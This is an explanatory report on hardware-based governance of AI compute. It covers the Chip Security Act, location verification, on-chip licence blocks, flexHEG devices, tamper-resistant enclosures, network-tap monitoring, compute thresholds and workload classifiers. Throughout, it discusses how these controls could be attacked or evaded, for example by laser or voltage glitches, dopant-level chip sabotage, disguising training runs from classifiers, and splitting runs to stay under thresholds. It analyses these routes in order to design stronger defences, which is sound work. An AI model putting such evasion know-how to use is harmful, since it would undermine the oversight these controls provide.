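Congress has been considering a more modest measure, location verification, which estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its signing key or placing another device close to the server to answer for it. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

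The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, although the industry opposed the bill.

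CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examined a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also put off measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. These limits did little to reassure China. When legislators moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

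On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the plan needed. Congress usually passes the defence bill every year, but as of 4 December its negotiators had not yet published the final text.

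If it becomes law, the Chip Security Act would help the American government find out where a chip is. It would not share control of compute, because it would not give anyone else the right to approve or refuse a job. The committee's text also applies only to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not cover a cluster inside the United States, such as the one at New Carlisle.

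## Off-switches built into the chip's own circuits

The company that signs a chip's firmware can remove a firmware lock whenever it wants. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed building the lock into the chip's circuitry, where updates can't change it. Each AI accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would check licences independently and control a small part of the chip's normal operation.

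The aim is to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Petrie designed the off-switches mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers. Stopping a state that openly tries to unlock chips it possesses is harder, and Petrie treats that as an ambition.

### One licence, from request to expiry

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the part of the chip it controls does nothing. Each block then generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, from electrical noise. Ordinary circuitry on the chip gathers the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authorizers. If the authorizers agree, they sign each nonce, and the signature serves as the licence.

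The licences return by the same route. Nobody has to trust the messengers, because each block checks each licence's signature against a public key the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation the block permits. In Petrie's simplest example, the operation is to send a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops directing packets and the chip's calculation fails.

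Each licence works only for the nonce it was issued for. Petrie allows for about 36 trillion past licences, roughly the number that a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years if each block used two a day. The chance that a new nonce matches one from any of those licences is about 1 in 10²⁵, so the blocks don't need to record used licences or rely on the scarce fuses that limited the firmware design.

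A deadman's switch is a device that stops working unless it is regularly renewed. It would stop stolen chips even if the thief hid them somewhere shielded from radio and cut off from the internet, where a stop signal could not reach them. It would also let people who objected to a job stop it by withholding consent, whereas a stop signal would require them to agree on a command and get it delivered.

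As with firmware licences, anyone who seized a running cluster could use it until the allowance ran out. Petrie suggests making the allowance last for days, so that owners have time to repair a broken connection. An outsider could stop the cluster sooner by cutting its electricity for longer than the backup supply lasted, because the allowance returns to zero at every restart.

Hardware can also slow a chip down without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) simulates limits on a chip's memory system that cut performance by up to 80%.

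### How much of the chip the blocks would use

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie allows 9,000 logic gates for it, which is 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and rounds this up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

This estimate is probably too low. Petrie's signatures use ECDSA, which relies on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve, and larger curves make the private key harder to find. The 9,000 gates come from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor for a 163-bit curve. Its designers, Wenger and Hutter, also built complete signature checkers for somewhat larger curves. In *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, they report 15,747 gates for one version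 and 16,618 for another, which would bring 10,000 blocks to about 0.8% of an H100. The 256-bit curves in common use today would need still more gates.

Ansari also considers 40,000 transistors per block barely enough, because the blocks would need extra circuitry to resist physical attacks. Some of that circuitry would hide secrets, and the blocks in Petrie's main design have none because they only check signatures. Detectors for electrical interference would still take space. But even if each block needed four times Petrie's allowance, 10,000 blocks would occupy only 2% of the chip, and a manufacturer could use only 1,000.

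The checks would also use too little energy to be an obstacle. By Wenger and Hutter's measurements, 10,000 checks would use about 0.6 joules, roughly what an H100 at full power uses in a millisecond. Fitting thousands of blocks among circuits with very tight timing may be harder, and Petrie accepts that this could complicate the chip's physical design.

### Why thousands of blocks favour the defender

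Attackers normally have the advantage in computer security because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders must fix them all. Petrie's design reverses this for attacks on individual circuits. Bypassing one block unlocks only a small piece of the chip, so the attacker must also bypass the others without damaging the working circuits beside them. If a technique bypasses 99.9% of blocks cleanly and ruins the rest, the chance of unlocking a whole chip with 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

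That calculation assumes an attacker must defeat every block. Petrie says this in one place but writes in another that defeating a majority would be enough. Manufacturers routinely sell chips with some faulty units switched off, so an attacker might settle for a chip that only partly works. Petrie wants auditors to confirm that several blocks guard every path through the chip, which would make it harder to unlock even part of it.

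Petrie considers attacks that include reusing licences, writing programs that avoid the guarded paths, disturbing a check with voltage or laser light, editing the circuit with an ion beam, and reading out secrets. Using thousands of blocks makes the physical attacks far more laborious, but doesn't help against a weakness in the cryptography or a flaw planted during design or manufacture, since either would affect every identical block. A flaw in signing software shared by all keyholders causes the same problem, however many keyholders there are.

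To catch planted flaws, Petrie proposes that inspectors take apart and photograph a random sample of chips. If a factory left the blocks out of 10,000 chips in a run of a million, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the H100's launch price, the 300 chips would cost about $10 million. A subtle flaw would be harder to catch, even if it were in every chip, because the inspectors might not recognise it.

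### A quorum, or several keys in the circuit

Petrie names domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorizers, but otherwise leaves authorization decisions outside the paper's scope and lists approval by several independent parties as future work. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model for governing AI agents, treats the question of who authorizes as central, because whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority.

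Petrie suggests a quorum of independent parties as a defence against key theft. If the quorum produces a threshold signature, each block needs only one public key, and the keyholders can change their membership without modifying the chips.

The manufacturer could instead build several public keys into the circuit and have each block require, say, six valid signatures out of nine. Each keyholder would make its key independently, and every licence would show who had approved it. A block could check the signatures one after another on the same circuit, so the extra signatures would mainly add time. The major disadvantage is that the keyholders could not be changed. If a government left the agreement or fell in a coup, the chips would keep accepting its key for as long as they worked.

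The quorum is therefore better for an agreement among many states, provided that the keyholders generate the key jointly. Separate keys might suit two or three rivals who distrust one another's software. These rivals could also divide the blocks among themselves, with each state designing and licensing its own. Petrie does not propose this, and it would give every state a veto.

Both arrangements require far more signatures than firmware licences do. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, needs 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Threshold ECDSA would be awkward at this rate because of its extra steps. The keyholders could sign one short summary of all the nonces if each block could check that its own was included, but Petrie's design does not provide that check.

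The nonces could also leak data. A doctored random number generator could hide stolen data in numbers that looked random, and the recipients might include a rival government. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for the whole cluster in each round of licensing.

### If the signing keys are lost

Someone who destroyed every copy of the signing key could disable every chip once the last allowances ran out. Nobody could issue new licences, and no update could make the chips accept a different key. A state with few licensed chips of its own might find such an attack attractive.

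Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, special hardware to store the keys, and strict control over who enters the buildings. Backups of the complete key would undermine shared control, though, because anyone who decrypted one could sign alone. The keyholders would do better to back up their individual shares.

Under a 6-of-9 rule, the key is lost only if at least four shares are lost. If each keyholder has an independent 1% chance of permanently losing a share, the chance of losing the key is about 1 in 800,000, compared with 8.6% if all nine must sign. While at least six shares remain, their holders can also replace a lost one. If the circuit instead contains nine separate keys, the holders cannot replace a lost key, so a single loss permanently turns a 6-of-9 rule into 6-of-8.

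Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips its own key, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. This would also limit the damage if a key were lost, but the keyholders would have more keys to guard.

### A signature method that cannot change

ECDSA became a riskier choice in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. The advisory, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), told them to look for ECDSA on any curve except the large curves P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that P-384 can only be a stopgap.

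The evidence for the weakness is indirect. No public paper explains it (int08h, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026), and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat. Quantum computers are a separate danger to the same signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit key in minutes.

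Anyone who could forge the signatures could license every chip that relied on them, however many blocks each chip had. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use quantum-resistant signatures, so that a forger who had broken ECDSA would still have to get past the others. Valsorda considers ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme, sound. But its signatures take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, and checking them requires larger circuits, which Petrie's area estimate doesn't cover.

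Petrie sketches two other kinds of block that use no public keys. In one, the block and the authorizer share a secret key for AES encryption. The other uses no cryptography. The block stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must supply 50 that the block picks at random. After five years an eavesdropper might know half the bits, and Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would take about a year. It could take less if the attacker kept requesting new challenges until an easy one came up.

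These blocks would still work if public-key cryptography were broken, but they make control harder to share. Keyholders can't use an ordinary threshold signature to license them, and whoever loads the secrets at the factory could keep a copy. Each added kind of block also adds another secret that could be lost and another possible fault that could stop a legitimate chip.

### How long it would take

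Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, and Ansari rates hardware off-switches as requiring R&D. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

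*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working, outside any hardware rules. Their share of total computing power could shrink quickly. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had off-switches, chips without them would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. Together, though, these older chips could still repeat the largest training runs from before off-switches were introduced.

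## The flexHEG device and how well hardware can resist tampering

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a device that might distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast, which an off-switch can't do. The device, called a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), seals an AI chip in a protective enclosure with a much smaller computer, the guarantee processor, which monitors the chip's work and can block it. The processor's rules are software, so they can change as AI changes. One possible rule would require several states to approve a large new training run. Keyholders could then approve a particular job, whereas firmware licences and off-switches let them approve only an amount of chip time.

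David Dalrymple, who conceived the device, originally wanted it to enforce its rules without reporting to anyone, so that no authority would know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for early versions. A chip can't detect intent, since a program that looks for software vulnerabilities does the same calculations whether its user means to fix or exploit them. And nobody could justify relying on unproven enclosures without occasional inspections, which require a register of the devices and their locations. The proposal therefore ranges from devices that would only give the owner signed evidence to show to others to devices that would enforce rules signed by a group of states.

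### Checking the chip's work

AI chip designs are trade secrets, and few outsiders could audit 80 billion transistors even if the designs were published. A guarantee processor could be small and slow, with a design that anyone could inspect. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of the same series, suggests making it about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The developer's software would declare each calculation as the chip performed it, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample and compare the results. If it rechecked one calculation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 calculations would have roughly a 0.5% chance of avoiding detection.

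The devices could use these records to sign a statement that, for example, a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing anything else. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes of records a second, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for every device to keep a full copy. The devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves, and making that work would require substantial research.

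### The interlock

If the guarantee processor merely sat beside the chip, an attacker might feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, which puts it on the only path by which data enter or leave the chip. The operator can't bypass it without cutting the chip off from the cluster. Before a large job starts, the devices would form a cluster as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
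2. Each guarantee processor sends its part of this list to an outside authority and requests permission, perhaps for a limited time.
3. If the authority agrees, it returns a signed certificate and the public keys of the approved devices.
4. Each guarantee processor picks a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data, and sends that key only to the approved devices.
5. Those devices use the session key to decrypt the data they receive.

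A chip that is not on the list receives only unreadable data, so a developer couldn't secretly enlarge an approved cluster. If the certificate required signatures from six of nine keyholders, no large job could start until six had signed. However, each device uses the same session key for every device it sends to, so an attacker who broke into one device could read or fake messages from every device that had sent it a key.

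Choosing where to put the interlock means trading off how much data it must encrypt against how much of the chips' activity it can monitor. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting these flows would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power. The easiest place to start is therefore the network interface controller, which connects a server to the wider network. Data-centre companies such as Amazon already use their own versions of this component. But the links between the 72 chips in a rack don't pass through it. To monitor activity inside the rack, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory through a connection whose data a skilled attacker might falsify.

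### Firmware, retrofit or a new chip

Petrie and Aarne compare three ways to add a guarantee processor. The times in the table run from the start of serious work, and the shorter ones depend on integration going smoothly.

| Version | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware for processors already on the chip | 2–4 years | Only the manufacturer can sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit the hardware |
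| A separate component fitted to existing machines | 2–4 years | An attacker can detach it more easily |
| Circuits integrated into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Chips already sold can't have it |

In the last estimate, changing the leading chip designs takes one to four years, and older chips stop being useful at the frontier 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The development and roll-out times that Ansari cites for on-chip mechanisms total 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices in use by 2027, because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 may still be running when the most dangerous systems appear. By their figures, only a retrofit that began in 2025 could come close to meeting that date. If a manufacturer started integrating the circuits in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034.

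Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes detailed readings of a chip's power use. The prototype tests one of the measurements a guarantee processor could rely on, but it is far from a sealed device that blocks unauthorised jobs. In April 2026 Ansari still rated flexHEG as requiring R&D. Petrie and Aarne thought an outside group with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version with a tamper-evident enclosure, although fitting it to leading data centres would need chip designers or operators to cooperate.

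Demand for better security may fund part of the work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Those consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for protecting model weights eighth in importance among areas for progress. Such a module would protect a company's secrets from theft. It need not restrict the company itself, but its enclosure could be useful in a flexHEG.

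### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

Someone who reached the wires inside a flexHEG could feed the guarantee processor false data or cut it out of the circuit. A tamper-evident enclosure would leave traces of the attack for an inspector to find, though this would deter only people who fear being caught. Seals and cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, might be enough. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt them to AI data centres within one to three years. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but doing so on a large share of the devices in a building, in view of cameras, would be much harder.

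A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as it detects an attack. Its walls typically contain a fine conducting mesh, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if a drill breaks the mesh. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running if somebody unplugs the device.

Erasing the device's keys protects its secrets and prevents it from signing false statements, but an attacker might still be able to use the AI chip, so the response to tampering must also destroy the chip. Engineers could fit existing hardware with capacitors that release a destructive voltage. New chips could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that would close permanently and leave the chip inoperable. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which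 burns hot enough to destroy its components. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

Engineers could do without the battery by deriving the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function converts tiny manufacturing variations, such as those in the mesh, into a secret number. Damage to the mesh changes the number and destroys the key. However, measuring these variations can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked that firmware, attackers could use it to unlock all their devices.

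Sealed enclosures also make data centres harder to run. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for the air or coolant that removes it is a possible way in for an attacker. Repairs are difficult too, because technicians couldn't open a sealed enclosure to replace a part, so it might need spare chips inside. Petrie and Aarne point to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones.

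If one device in 1,000 destroyed itself by accident each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3.4 million at the H100's launch price. The owner of a cluster worth billions could tolerate that, but not a fault that destroyed every chip at once.

### What FIPS 140-3 certifies

The closest benchmark is FIPS 140-3, the American standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Of its four levels, level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, while level 4 requires an enclosure that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

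The same certificate would be weaker evidence for a flexHEG. The standard aims to keep keys secret, which a device can do by erasing them in time, whereas a flexHEG may also have to destroy a working chip. The certified devices are security modules, which don't have to shed as much heat as an AI accelerator. A certificate also applies to a design, so it can't rule out a flaw that someone planted in particular units at the factory. It also doesn't show how much an attack would cost a state. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best enclosures now available, but find it hard to estimate the cost of breaking each additional device.

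### Breaking one device or 100,000

This cost matters because anyone running a frontier-scale job needs many chips. In Ansari's lowest tier, companies would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads, which existing protections such as secure boot can in principle address. In the middle tier, well-funded groups outside government could buy equipment that extracts secrets from a chip's power use or disrupts a check with a voltage glitch. Ansari expects a flexHEG to resist such attacks better than Petrie's scattered off-switch blocks because designers can concentrate their defences in one enclosure, although this also creates a single point of failure.

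State laboratories, the top tier, have to rewire chips one at a time. Suppose a state had 100 teams, each able to open one enclosure a day. The teams would need 1,000 days to free 100,000 chips if every chip had its own enclosure, but only about two weeks if each enclosure held a rack of 72. The rate is invented, but the difference matters because larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop and so may come first. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software would be worse, since a state that found one might exploit it on every device it owned.

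Ansari argues that hardware is secure enough if breaking it costs companies and non-state groups more than complying, and if an attack by a state leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. This standard suits a treaty whose members want to appear compliant, but it is too low for a lock that must stop a government that has openly abandoned the treaty. Such a lock would need a self-destructing enclosure, which might only delay the government if states can break those too.

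### Trust between rival blocs

A country that makes flexHEG devices could plant a backdoor, either to escape the rules or to sabotage other countries' chips. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest publishing the flexHEG design and having experts from each side challenge every choice in it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software or a logic circuit is correct, but they can't do the same for a tamper-resistant enclosure. The makers of the best enclosures also reveal little about how their products work. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that rivals may need to design a new one together.

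If the blocs couldn't agree on one processor, each could make its own to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be of little use. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could accept the security overhead rising from, say, 5% to 10%. A more serious drawback is that either bloc could disable the devices by making its processor give a different output. A third processor and a two-out-of-three vote would prevent this, but two makers could then collude to outvote the third.

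Even a sound design may be altered at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers from each bloc, continuous video monitoring and independent testing. Producers would allocate finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't count on receiving a compromised batch. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and take detailed images of the circuits in some of them.

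If a saboteur alters n devices and each has a chance p of being sampled, the chance that none is sampled is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that inspectors examine at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 63%. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors recognise the alteration only half the time.

| Altered devices | Chance of detection if inspectors always recognise the flaw | Chance if they recognise it half the time |
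|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Sampling works well against a government that wants a secret cluster of 10,000 altered devices, but it offers little protection against a thief who needs only one, for example to extract a finished model. Some flaws may also be almost impossible to recognise. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

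### Watching the cables instead

In 2026 Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argued that rivals don't need a chip they both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would monitor the network cables around the AI chips instead:

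1. Inspectors make sure that a group of perhaps a few hundred chips can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A simple device on each cable, called a network tap, computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that identifies data without revealing them.
3. Glass splitters send identical copies of the hashes to the operator and the inspecting state, while the operator keeps the traffic itself.
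4. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on the site.
5. At least three computers from different suppliers repeat the work. The operator trusts one, the inspecting state another and a third party the last. They release a brief verdict only if they agree.

Each side has to trust only its own computers and simple optical parts, such as the splitters, which it can examine under a microscope. Operators could add the system to existing data centres. Cankaya's targets are to install it in weeks or months and for less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun to study network taps and has run early tests of a related method, which overwrites a machine's memory and then checks that no hidden data remain.

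The system suits inference better than training. Chips that train a model together exchange so much data that inspectors would have to put the whole cluster inside one perimeter or tap its much faster internal cables. A check could fail because of cheating, a software bug or a random error, and the two sides would need an agreed way to find out which. Inspectors also can't tap a data centre they don't know exists. FlexHEG has a similar gap because it doesn't cover chips made without the device. Aarne and Petrie would address this gap with registers of chips and factories, backed by inspections and intelligence agencies.

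The most important ability the alternative gives up is blocking a job. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the risk of being caught even once can deter it. A government that no longer cared about being caught could expel the guards, disconnect the taps and keep using the chips at full speed. Other states would soon notice that the hashes had stopped, but the system would give them no way to stop the chips.

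Monitoring could still help keyholders decide when to withhold permission. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a chip's next operating licence could depend on evidence that its recent work followed the rules. Network taps could supply some of that evidence, and a simple licence lock could block unlicensed use, so rivals wouldn't have to trust a processor that judges every workload. They would still have to trust the lock, which would need to withstand an owner determined to break it.

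## Applying the rule only to frontier-scale runs

Keyholders could not review every AI job in the world, and a hospital that trains a model to read scans should not need signatures from six governments. Limiting the rule to AI accelerators already exempts almost everyone. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. But universities, start-ups and cloud customers use the same accelerators as the frontier laboratories, so the rule also needs a threshold, and the hardware needs a way to detect when a job crosses it.

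### Where proposed agreements draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling frontier AI by international agreement. Four set thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

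| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, banned above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, banned above 10²⁰ |

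So far, laws have used compute thresholds only to trigger duties such as reporting. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari points out that both relied on developers' own figures. A shared-control scheme could start requiring signatures at the lower of two thresholds.

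The number of organisations this would affect depends on how fast their machines are. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's speed at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, it is about half that, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40% of full speed, ten thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

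| Cluster at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. If so, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP affects only organisations with roughly 1,000 or more H100s, which would have cost $34 million at the launch price, and a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP affects only those with about 100,000 or more.

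By the same arithmetic, some of the limits overlap. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. The largest permitted cluster could reach only about 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, so their ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would rarely stop a run that the speed limit allowed. The cluster that trained Grok 4 would have been about ten times faster than the speed limit, although the run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was below the limit on total compute.

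### Chips that work quickly only within a pod

One way to leave small users alone is to sell chips that can't form a large cluster. In the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024, the chips come in a pod and exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside it. If the pod detects an extra chip or altered firmware, it disables itself. Its owner needs no licence, and nobody has to know what the pod is computing.

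Ansari describes one version that limits communication outside the pod to 1 gigabyte a second, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment. An H100's direct links to its neighbours carry 900 gigabytes a second. Suppose two pods are training a model with a trillion weights and must exchange an update of two bytes per weight, or 2,000 gigabytes. This takes about two seconds at 900 gigabytes a second and 33 minutes at 1. But if the limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 72 chips could divide the transfer among them and finish in 28 seconds. The rule would therefore have to limit the pod as a whole.

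With the fixed set, no one can approve a larger job. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative that suits shared control better, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and can communicate with only a limited number of other chips, and a trusted authority can raise or lower this cap. If raising it required signatures from six of nine keyholders, small users could work under the default cap without involving them, while a laboratory would need their consent to assemble a frontier-scale cluster.

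In both versions, a few compromised devices might be enough to link pods that are supposed to be separate, whereas an attacker has to defeat an off-switch on every chip. Faulty chips are another difficulty, because technicians in large clusters replace them regularly and the other chips in a fixed set have to recognise the replacements.

Training methods that need little communication between sites could make the bandwidth limit obsolete. Ansari reports that start-ups have already used them to train models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative and found no analysis of what limit would block frontier training without blocking large scientific jobs. The limit would also do little to restrict inference, because thousands of pods could each run their own copy of a finished model.

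### Counting operations without counting them twice

A FLOP counter measures how much computation a job performs, rather than measuring the machine it runs on. The H100 already has counters for its own operations, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a hostile owner because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. A flexHEG's guarantee processor could keep a more trustworthy count. Combining the counts from thousands of chips that exchange results is harder.

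Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its answer back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by attaching a list to every message, with a separate entry for each chip:

1. A sends its result with the list "A: 2,000".
2. B adds its own work and returns "A: 2,000; B: 1,000".
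3. A compares this with its own list and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The total is 3,000, which is correct.
4. If A performs another 500 operations, its entry rises to 2,500. When B next hears from A, it replaces the old entry instead of adding to it.

Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips needs only about 30 megabytes. Every device would have a record of how much computation could have influenced the data it holds, and could halt at the threshold unless it had a certificate from the keyholders.

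A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a large run into smaller ones and passing off the results of each as fresh data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for the data entering the system, or that the devices could accept only data that had existed for some time. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the nine delays between them would add up to 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and say 30).

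These defences would be a nuisance for a chatbot, which has to answer new questions immediately. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data in and keep a record of the total. Their method may also miss work whose results the developer throws away, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

### Recognising training from its power use

Workload classifiers infer the type of job from outward signs such as electricity use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy, measured in cloud settings where customers were not disguising their work. Researchers have since tested classifiers against deliberate evasion.

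The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. It detected 43–87% of training under the hardest disguises, which were designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once. This multi-chip result is more relevant to frontier-scale runs, although the largest machines they tested had only eight chips.

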